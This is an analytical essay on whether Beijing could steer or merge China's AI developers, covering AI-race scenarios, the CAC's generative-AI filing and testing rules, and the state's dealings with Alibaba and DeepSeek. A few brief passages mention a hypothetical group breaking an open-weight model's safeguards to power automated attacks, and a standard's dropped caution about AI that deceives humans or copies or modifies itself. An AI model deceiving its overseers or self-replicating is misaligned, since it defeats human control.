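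In Plateau, the slowest of these futures, models run short of good training data and improve only in narrow tasks. By early 2027 policymakers have stopped believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge, so neither government has much reason to concentrate its industry. CFG describes progress flattening by late 2026. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives evidence against such a slowdown, since Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with access to the model than in all of 2025.

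Plateau has two endings. In one, AI becomes an ordinary tool, which requires no particular action from Beijing. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an American open-weight model in December 2027, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks. In the first half of 2028, the United States, the EU and China hastily ban openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By CFG's own account, the largest public models had already been trained with more than ten times that amount by mid-2026, so the ban covers everything near the frontier.

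A developer in China would then have to stop publishing its best models within months. Beijing would only need to block releases, and it already licenses public AI services and restricts some technology exports. CFG mentions the Chinese ban in one clause and offers no evidence that it would hold. A leaky ban would let out more dangerous models, but it would change little in the scenario because dangerous weights are already on the internet and no government can recall them.

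Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt even tools that work well. They prefer policies that make society resilient to misuse, and they doubt that governments can keep powerful models in a few hands as knowledge spreads and training costs fall. Their argument does not address Beijing's control over its laboratories, but their doubt about restricting models is relevant to Plan A, whose supporters partly share it. Alexander expects that cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models, and he gives this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades.

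Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to AI 2027 in July 2025. He accepted its fast timeline for the sake of argument but disputed the ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone. He argued that a world with AI that powerful would also have far better defences against engineered diseases and hacking, and that people could use AI of their own to resist manipulation. He concluded that there is less to gain from letting one company or country get far ahead. His reply also does not address whether the Party can command DeepSeek.

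### What each kind of story needs from Beijing

| Scenario | Abilities Beijing needs | How fast Beijing acts | Evidence for them | If Beijing lacks them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027 | Know, steer and merge | About a year from mid-2026 | Detailed chip counts, little on the merger | DeepCent falls further behind |
| *Situational Awareness* | Steer; also stop, if Beijing accepts American rules | Once leaders take superintelligence seriously | Industrial record | China is a weaker rival |
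| Anthropic's second scenario | Know, and steer adoption | Control exists already; military use within weeks | State spending and army purchases | The Party gets the best models later |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Know, stop and steer | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035 | Few chipmakers, visible data centres | Hidden projects, or a deal Washington stops trusting |
| CFG's Plateau, attack ending | Stop open publication | First half of 2028 | None for this step | More open models appear |
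| *AI as Normal Technology* | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | The argument stands |
| Buterin's reply | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | The argument stands |

In a race, Beijing can be a dangerous rival even if it only partly succeeds in concentrating AI development. If it wins over DeepSeek and gets half of the new chips, but Tencent keeps its own researchers, the Chinese project is slower but still exists. Anthropic's second scenario doesn't require this concentration, since the Chinese companies catch up separately.

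Under a treaty, Beijing has to restrain every laboratory with enough chips to matter, including those founded after it signs. It can tolerate a small project escaping its control, because one with a thirtieth of the compute would take years to become dangerous, but it can't tolerate a large company secretly continuing development.

On the evidence so far, Beijing is better at stopping companies, as when it halted Ant Group's share listing, than at combining them. That makes the treaty look like the more realistic demand. But Plan A needs Beijing to control training itself, including research that a company may never release, and the 2023 rules don't extend that far.

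American arguments about China sometimes assume both that Beijing could commit its whole industry to a race and that no agreement with it could hold. These assumptions are compatible if the worry about an agreement is that China's leaders would cheat, but much harder to reconcile if the worry is that Chinese companies would not obey Beijing.

A merger would also change what Beijing would have to do under a treaty. In AI 2027's race ending, the General Secretary can offer to pause because he has one project to stop, at one main site. In Plan A, he would have to stop DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and any new start-up, while each suspects the others are still training.

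## What must a developer file before offering a model to the public, and what does the regulator learn?

The CAC's power to delay a chatbot's launch developed from rules for news feeds and short-video apps. The filing procedure deals mainly with the content a system might produce for its users, and much less with the system's capabilities.

### From news feeds to chatbots

China regulated recommendation algorithms first, in rules that took effect in March 2022 and cover systems that personalise feeds, rank search results or schedule work. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. Companies must let users switch personalisation off, and may not use what they know about a customer to charge an unreasonable price. A company whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people must also assess the algorithm's security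 and file it with the CAC. The later rules use the same test to decide who has to file.

The deep-synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. They apply to software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and they require both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies the technology to file, so one model can be filed twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about the filing system between April and June 2024.

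The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Industry figures and lawyers also objected publicly, as Sun and Zeng describe in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, compared the draft with the two earlier sets of rules and called information control a central goal of all three. Carnegie thought a chatbot might never be able to meet the draft's demand for "true and accurate" output.

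Since the Interim Measures took effect that August, regulators have added rules for particular kinds of output. Since September 2025, a labelling standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible mark and one hidden in the file. Rules for human-like services, in which an AI talks to users as if it were a person, came into force in July 2026.

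### What the CAC softened

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, into English. Comparing it with the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows how much changed in three months.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
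| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take measures to improve those qualities |
| Security assessment | Submit to the CAC before serving the public | Carry out if the service could sway opinion or mobilise people |
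| Illegal output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Providers sign agreements with registered users |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension |

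The CAC gave up little in some of these concessions. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, far less than the privacy law already allowed. The clause on real identities referred to a duty in the Cybersecurity Law, so that duty may still apply without the clause. The CAC's main concession was on accuracy. A developer can show that it has taken measures to reduce false answers, but nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never gives one.

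The final text also added two provisions that were not in the draft. Providers must report illegal content when they find it, and the CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. As in the draft, officials who inspect a service can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, but they must now keep commercial secrets confidential.

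The most important change for control over frontier models is in Article 2. In the English translation, the draft covered the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence is more ambiguous and may have covered only companies that develop or use such products to serve the public. On the broader reading, the CAC's rules on training data would have applied even to a model that was never released to the public.

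The final Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Because "use" is exempt, a company could put a model to work on its own AI research, as DeepCent does in AI 2027, without filing anything under these rules. It could also run a chatbot only for people outside the mainland.

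The intelligence law still applies to such a company, but officials would need to know what to look for, and the Interim Measures give the company no reason to tell them.

### One chatbot's path to approval

A start-up that has trained a chatbot and wants to open it to the public usually begins with the algorithm filing, the older of the two procedures. It files online, giving the CAC its name, the form of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. The 2022 provisions let a company do this up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise's sources called the step relatively easy and largely a formality.

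The generative AI filing is much harder. The CAC set it up alongside the older system without writing a separate regulation. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later", one Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise. The start-up submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials in the provincial cyberspace office accounts to try the model before release.

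Most of what goes into these documents follows a technical standard. TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, in February 2024. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among its drafters, so several of the companies that have to pass the tests helped write them.

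Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A sample is "qualified" if it contains none of the 31 risks.

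| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% qualified |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% qualified |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% qualified |
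| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The two refusal rates come from TC260-003. The other figures appear in both versions, though the national standard applies the training-data samples separately to text, images, audio and video.

Under these pass marks, a company can find 160 bad items among 4,000 and still use the data, and a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before the company's filters remove anything, so users should see fewer bad answers. The keyword list covers only the political and discrimination risks, which also account for most of the minimum number of test questions.

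A developer cannot train its chatbot to avoid politics altogether, because the model has to answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must not harm "the national image", which is one of the listed risks. This is harder than refusing, and it requires the developer to shape the opinions the model expresses as well as its tone.

The start-up runs all these tests itself. It may hire an outside assessor, but Bit Wise reported in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that essentially nobody had done so. TC260-003 requires three managers to sign the report, including the company's legal representative. A company can admit that it falls short of a requirement if it explains what it has done and how it will comply. It could also lie, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise argued that companies may train on forbidden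 data and conceal it. Several lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce. CSET, in a note on its translation of the national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), likewise calls it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

Officials then use the test accounts to question the model themselves. No published document lists their questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that they would focus on content. NetEase, an internet company that sells compliance services, says that provincial offices often require higher scores than those in the standard. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase has a commercial reason to make the process sound demanding, but the lawyers also described several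 rounds in which a company retrains its model and submits it again. One of them said that a company cannot really fail because it can adjust the model and try again, though some get stuck doing this for a long time.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the provincial office then tests the model and reaches its own view or only passes the documents to the CAC in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. The provincial offices announce the models that have passed, and the CAC compiles their announcements into a national list. For a newly developed model, the whole process takes two to five months.

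If the start-up had built its product on a model that another company had already filed, it could have registered the product with the local cyberspace office, a lighter procedure than filing. A travel company that adds DeepSeek's model to its booking app, for instance, would normally register the app.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, co-author of *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the generative AI filing. Zhang's description fits registration better, and the two may disagree partly because they looked at different companies. The procedure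 was changing from month to month at the time of the interviews, and some details have probably changed since.

The draft of the Interim Measures required companies to submit an assessment "before" serving the public. The final text dropped that word, but the CAC still required approval before launch. Someone who read only the Interim Measures would therefore underestimate the CAC's power over launches.

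### The risks that dropped out

TC260-003 contained one sentence about the dangers that worry AI scenario writers. It instructed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned using AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. The document set no test, sample or pass mark for any of these risks, so a company could comply by stating that it was paying attention to them.

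The drafters of the national standard removed the sentence from their draft, as Bit Wise noticed in 2024. The final standard has nothing equivalent in its requirements or its list of risks, so a file can meet the standard in full without any measurement of the model's capabilities. The drafters may have wanted to keep only what an assessor could check, and Beijing may deal with such dangers elsewhere.

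The national standard also drops a requirement directly relevant to AI 2027's story about chips. TC260-003 required providers to assess the supply of the chips and computing power they used for training, including whether that supply would continue, and to report the result. The national standard adds other requirements, such as checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a phone. But the regulator no longer has a routine reason to ask a start-up which chips it trained on. A government that planned to collect those chips would need that information first.

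### How many models have passed

The published totals have grown quickly. According to Bit Wise, 190 models had completed the generative AI filing by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), citing CAC figures, reports 748 filings and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. Of those, 446 filings and 330 registrations came in 2025.

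In January and February 2026 the CAC added 48 filings and 46 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April. Adding these to the earlier counts gives 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April 2026. In July the CAC announced seven more filings of a newer kind, for AI services that run on phones.

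The totals are weak evidence of how strict the CAC is, because it publishes only completed filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. But research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release some of them. The other models without a completed filing could have been waiting for review, undergoing retraining or facing objections from the CAC, and the published lists don't show which.

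A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of applications and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and reduce costs for companies. In 2025 the CAC cleared about 37 services a month. Either the staff grew or the reviews became quicker, and officials would learn less about each model from quicker reviews.

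### What happens to companies that break the rules

Most of the enforcement that regulators have publicised in 2026 concerned content and small products. In February the CAC acted against people who spread false information without AI labels, and the market regulator published five examples of unfair competition involving AI, according to the February issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits and Tree. In July the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against disorder in AI applications, according to Merits and Tree.

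That is about ten times the number of services and applications that the CAC had filed or registered by the end of April. Some of the 14,000 may have passed the process and broken the rules later, but most cannot have been on the lists. Many AI products therefore launch without going through filing, and the CAC finds them afterwards. It can remove thousands of them in a few months, but it evidently failed to prevent their launch.

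Unlike the makers of these apps, a frontier developer has millions of users, a known address and often a state investor, and it could not launch a chatbot without officials noticing. The 14,000 products are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba could evade the filing rules. They are better evidence about small teams that build on downloaded open-weight models, and evasion by such teams would matter if powerful models became cheap to run.

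The Interim Measures rely on other laws for most penalties. Where those laws do not apply, the harshest penalty is suspension of the service. The Measures do not authorize the CAC to seize a model, fine a company for training one or order a laboratory to stop.

### Six thousand records

The filings also give outsiders the best public data on who builds AI in China. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, examined more than 6,000 records through November 2025. She used two datasets. One covers generative AI services, both newly developed models and products that use existing ones. The other covers deep-synthesis algorithms, where she concentrated on the leading developers.

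Private companies have filed most of the models and products every year since 2023. They include Alibaba, the education company TAL and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State-owned enterprises have become more active but remain well behind. Inspur, a state-backed computing company, had seven models, and the telecoms operators China Telecom and China Mobile had five and three respectively. Universities and government offices mostly build specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering. Public hospitals had put five medical assistants into use, and state-controlled banks had seven customer-service bots.

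Qian also found that the leading developers are building different things. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, have concentrated on large general-purpose text models, and both founders talk about artificial general intelligence, but they are in a minority. Alibaba files tools for shopping and office work, Tencent files tools for entertainment, and the four largest technology companies all offer virtual people who can host livestreams. New filings rose sharply some months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a delay roughly as long as the review takes. Qian interprets the rise as companies hurrying to use R1 or compete with it.

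Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of all the models and products, and the top three for over 60%. Local governments encourage filing with cash rewards. Dozens of cities in the five provinces pay a one-time reward of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models. A reward of 5 million yuan, about $715,000, is more than the $535,000 the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model.

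These payments make the counts less reliable as a measure of progress. A company may file a minor model to collect the money, or file in whichever city pays more. Local officials also like large numbers. The Beijing government boasts of more than 200 filed models, 30% of the country's total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The number of filings in a province is also a poor guide to how good its best model is. A reader of Qian's article pointed out that Zhejiang has a relatively small share of the models although DeepSeek and Alibaba are based there.

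The rewards also complicate the picture of the CAC as a gatekeeper. The provincial cyberspace office may send a model back for more retraining while a city government in the same province offers its developer a large sum for passing review. Review has remained strict enough that companies still complain about it. But if Beijing wanted the provinces to be strict about frontier models, it would be asking them to slow down approvals that they have spent several years paying developers to obtain.

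Qian's title calls the industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Her data support the first half well. Many separate companies, mostly private, are releasing many different products, and nobody appears to have assigned them their tasks. The records are weaker evidence that there is no central plan. Her findings on ownership and location seem to rest on the smaller dataset of about a thousand entries, in which CivilGPT counts for as much as Alibaba's Qwen. The records do not show who holds a golden share, what an official said in a meeting or who received state money. Qian suspects that the state may have coordinated a burst of filings in mid-2023. The records also would not reveal a secret merger of laboratories like the one the General Secretary begins in AI 2027, because the old companies' entries would still be there and the new project would have filed nothing.

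### What the CAC can see and what it can stop

Qian lists several gaps in the records. The records track model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, dated to the company's first filing. Developers were supposed to file updates to their deep-synthesis algorithms, but only a few did, in 2022 and 2023. The records also omit models that a company uses only internally, services built for a single business client, military and other non-public research, and services offered abroad.

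The CAC knows more than the public registry shows, because it receives the full file and not just the summary. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that officials stay in contact with companies after a launch, much as they do with social media platforms. DeepSeek may well have told the CAC about R1 in advance. The national standard requires a company to have a procedure for reassessing its model after an "important" update, but it does not define "important", and the company carries out the assessment itself. The Interim Measures require companies to modify filings where necessary, but Qian's records suggest that few of those modifications become visible.

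Even so, an official would learn mostly about content from a complete file. It would show who built the model, where its training data came from, which words it blocks and how often it refuses to answer. It would not necessarily show how much computing power went into the model, whether the model could help someone write malware or how much of the company's research it now does. An inspector could find out all three by asking, because the Measures oblige providers to explain their algorithms and give technical assistance. But the CAC's tests focus on other questions, so inspectors would need to think of these themselves.

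The system's strong point is control over public access: the CAC can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public for as long as it likes and suspend a service that is already running. This power works best on large companies that earn their money from Chinese consumers. It has less effect on companies that sell mainly to businesses, though officials sometimes interpret "public" broadly enough to include their products, and least on companies that launch abroad while they wait for approval. It is unclear whether the power extends to publishing a model's weights, because the Measures regulate companies that provide a service, including through a programming interface, and do not mention companies that post a file for others to download. The sudden ban on open models in CFG's Plateau scenario might therefore need a new rule.

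The power over launches also gives officials some influence over things the rules do not cover. If they wanted DeepSeek to halt a training run, they could threaten action against its chatbot, and the threat would probably work. But they would first have to know about the training run, and they would not learn about it through the filing system.

Chinese regulators examine a model once, before launch, and leave later checks mostly to the company. A model that changed every day could therefore keep the same filing for years. A treaty like Plan A, where models that keep learning after release are in dispute, would require more checking after launch than this system provides.

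## How has Beijing treated Alibaba and DeepSeek?

Beijing applies its filing rules in much the same way to every company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public, but its dealings with individual companies vary far more. Regulators spent almost three years disciplining Alibaba, the e-commerce group that now makes the Qwen models, and then left it free to spend heavily on AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with no visible help from the state, and officials embraced it when its models were already close to the world's best.

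### Ant's suspended listing

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's banks thought like pawnshops and that its regulators were holding back innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the Alipay payment app and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Ant was due to begin trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November after selling about $34 billion of shares, more than any company had ever raised in a first listing. The central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top managers on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there, and Ant suspended its Hong Kong listing.

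Beijing stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech, although the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai sale only about two weeks before the halt. Officials already knew much about Ant, which had published a long prospectus. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi made the decision himself after the speech angered him. Regulators also had a good reason to worry. Ant kept only about 2% of the loans it arranged on its own books, so its partner banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would make an online lender fund at least 30% of any joint loan. Both motives could be real, and the speech may explain only why regulators acted that week.

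In December 2020 the market regulator began investigating Alibaba itself for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms, a practice known as "choose one of two". In April 2021 the regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, when the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba had to end the practice and send the regulator compliance reports for three years. Officials learned more about the company and changed how it treated merchants, but they didn't tell it what to build.

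Regulators steered Ant much harder. They told it to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to separate its payment app from its lending products. The overhaul took until July 2023, when they fined Ant another 7.1 billion yuan and announced that it had fixed most of the problems. Ma had given up control that January, when Ant changed its voting arrangements and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. Ant divided the votes he had controlled among ten people, including Ma, managers and employees, and the state received none. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou bought 10% of Ant's consumer-lending arm, though.

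Beijing never merged Alibaba with a competitor. It came closest in September 2021, when the industry ministry (MIIT) told Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms to stop blocking links to each other's services. Taobao, Alibaba's largest shopping site, began accepting Tencent's WeChat Pay only in September 2024, though the ministry hadn't asked for that. The two companies opened up to each other slowly under a regulator's pressure, whereas in AI 2027 the Chinese companies start sharing research insights at once and pool their data and computing power within about a year.

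### What the campaign achieved and what it cost

The campaign mostly achieved its stated aims. Alibaba gave up its exclusivity contracts, Ant's lending came under much stricter rules, and few founders have criticised regulators in public since. In 2021 officials also gained data security and privacy laws that they could use against any company. In August 2024 the market regulator declared that Alibaba had completed its three years of corrections.

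Alibaba's share price fell by about 80% between late October 2020 and October 2022. Other causes included the lockdown of Shanghai, Washington's threat to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges, and competition from the discount retailer Pinduoduo and ByteDance's Douyin. But the shares fell 8% on the day of the Ant suspension and 13% on the day the antitrust investigation opened, and those two drops are hard to attribute to anything else. Alibaba's workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 in the year to March 2023. Regulators had cracked down on tutoring companies and Didi in the same period, so several industries that hired young graduates were cutting back at once, and urban youth unemployment reached almost 20% in July 2022.

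The timing suggests that Beijing relented because of the economy. In April 2022 the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, promised to finish the "rectification" of internet platforms and support their healthy development. Shanghai was then in lockdown, and the economy grew by 3% that year against a target of about 5.5%. In December the leadership asked platform companies to create jobs and compete internationally. Fear of losing the AI race may have helped the change to last, but it can't have started it, because ChatGPT came out seven months after the Politburo meeting. Regulators had also got most of what they wanted from Alibaba by 2022, and they kept working on Ant for another year, which suggests that they were not simply backing down.

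In scenarios where Beijing suddenly takes over Chinese AI, the damage from a takeover matters as much as Beijing's power to carry it out. Beijing stopped Ant within days, but took more than two years to reorganise it and longer still to persuade investors that the campaign was over. A laboratory whose value lies in a few hundred researchers could suffer lasting damage in much less time.

### From the golden share to the front row

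The state acquired a permanent position inside Alibaba while it was easing the campaign. In January 2023 an entity linked to the CAC bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary connected with its video site Youku and its browser business, and a new director with the same name as a CAC official joined the board. The stake was a golden share like the one in ByteDance's main Chinese unit, but it was in a media business rather than Alibaba Cloud, which develops Qwen. It therefore gives the CAC a way to learn about and influence what people watch, but little information about AI training.

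On 17 February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, the first such meeting since 2018. Ma, who had no executive post at Alibaba, sat in the front row but didn't give a speech. The heads of Tencent, Huawei and the battery maker CATL also attended, as did DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Xi told them the time was right for private companies to show what they could do, and he expected those who got rich first to help others follow. The meeting produced no order, at least in public. Its effect came from the guest list, since people in Chinese business knew what had happened to Ma after his last well-known speech.

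A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Alibaba did not need officials to suggest this. Its cloud business earns money by renting out computing power, so it had its own reasons to build more, and its capital spending had already jumped from 17.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.8 billion in the fourth, before the meeting and before DeepSeek's R1. The meeting probably made a large public commitment feel safer. Alibaba has kept roughly to the plan, spending about 120 billion yuan in the year to September 2025, and its chief executive said that autumn that 380 billion might turn out to be too small.

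### Does Alibaba help the Chinese army?

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two reasons: Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds Beijing's stakes in the big state enterprises, and it contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The notice describes no product or service that Alibaba has supplied to the army. It does link some other companies to the army, including Tencent indirectly and the camera maker Hikvision directly.

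Alibaba sued on 23 June. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that in its petition the company denies any relationship with SASAC and points out that it has an independent board and no military licence. Alibaba also argues that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules.

That is a strong reply to the notice as written. MIIT licenses online services, so a test that treats its supervision as affiliation would cover almost every internet company in China and wouldn't distinguish military suppliers from ordinary businesses. Alibaba's relationship with the ministry has gone a little beyond regulation, though. Alibaba Cloud belonged to an MIIT partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. In December 2021 the ministry suspended it for six months for not promptly reporting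 a severe flaw that an Alibaba engineer had found in Log4j, a piece of software used across the internet. The engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software, as security researchers normally do.

In November 2025, the Financial Times described a White House memo containing a more serious accusation. According to the memo, Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and army access to customer data, such as payment records, and provides technical help for operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false. Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the memo because it is not public, and the Pentagon's notice the following June did not include the details.

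The lawsuit may not settle the factual question either. A court could uphold the designation because "affiliated" is a broad word, or strike it down because the Pentagon followed a poor procedure, without deciding whether Alibaba's engineers have ever worked for the army. Alibaba says that it answered the Pentagon's questions for months, received no reply, and learned of its designation by reading the Federal Register, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. Two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC, got off the list after suing. The drone maker DJI lost its case and is appealing. On 26 October 2026 a judge granted Alibaba an injunction, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with it. Alibaba remains on the list, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against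 Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

If Alibaba has sold cloud services to the army, that would make it a defence contractor, like several American cloud companies. The sales would add to what the army can do with commercial AI, but they wouldn't show that Beijing can direct Alibaba's research.

### A laboratory inside a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade Chinese shares, in 2015 with friends from university. The assets it managed had peaked at more than 100 billion yuan by 2021. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington restricted their sale to China. Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 to work on artificial general intelligence. He said at the time that venture capitalists hesitated to invest because they wanted a quick way to sell their stakes.

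High-Flyer therefore paid for DeepSeek's work until 2026, as CIW explains. No ministry is known to have funded the laboratory or chosen its research in those years. If anything, regulators made business harder for DeepSeek's parent by tightening the rules on computerised trading in 2024. Officials did know about DeepSeek, because its public chatbot had to pass through the CAC's filing procedure, but the filing would have covered mostly content.

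The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek's importance slightly before Wall Street did. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a 20 January 2025 meeting on the government's annual report, held the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later, American investors panicked and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs followed in February.

By then public bodies were quickly installing R1. China's three big telecoms operators, all state-owned, offered it on their clouds within weeks. The Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to handle documents and public requests, and state oil companies and hospitals followed. This adoption is weaker evidence of state control than it appears, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and a city government can run one on its own machines without paying the company or even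 telling it. DeepSeek gains prestige from this, and perhaps a reason to build what officials like. Officials get a useful tool, but they don't learn anything about the next model by using it.

The claims about DeepSeek and the army have the same problem. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the army's procurement records. DeepSeek did not comment. Procurement records can show that army units want to use its models, but the models are free to download, so 150 mentions would be unsurprising even if DeepSeek had no contact with the army. The records don't establish that DeepSeek helped willingly, which is the important part of the accusation.

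American agencies have not agreed on how to classify DeepSeek. The Pentagon's June 2026 list does not include it, but that list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. In July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with other companies' tools built on its models. The order calls DeepSeek a "privately owned" company, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), and rests partly on the risk that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems. This reasoning does not depend on who owns DeepSeek. Business Standard's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that, after the order became public in October, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' rights.

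### Who paid, who owns and who votes

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026 and raised twice as much in October. Early reports, such as Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), put the October round at about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). A later figure from The Information, which appears in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), is 105.5 billion yuan (close to $16 billion). DeepSeek has not published an amount.

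| Investor | June 2026 (billion yuan) | October 2026 (billion yuan) | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported | Controls the company |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | None |
| CATL, with its chairman | 5 | 10 | None |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 3 | 7.5 | None |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 | Yes in June; October terms not reported |
| Other state-backed investors | None | About 27 | None |
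| Total, including smaller investors | About 51 | 105.5 | |

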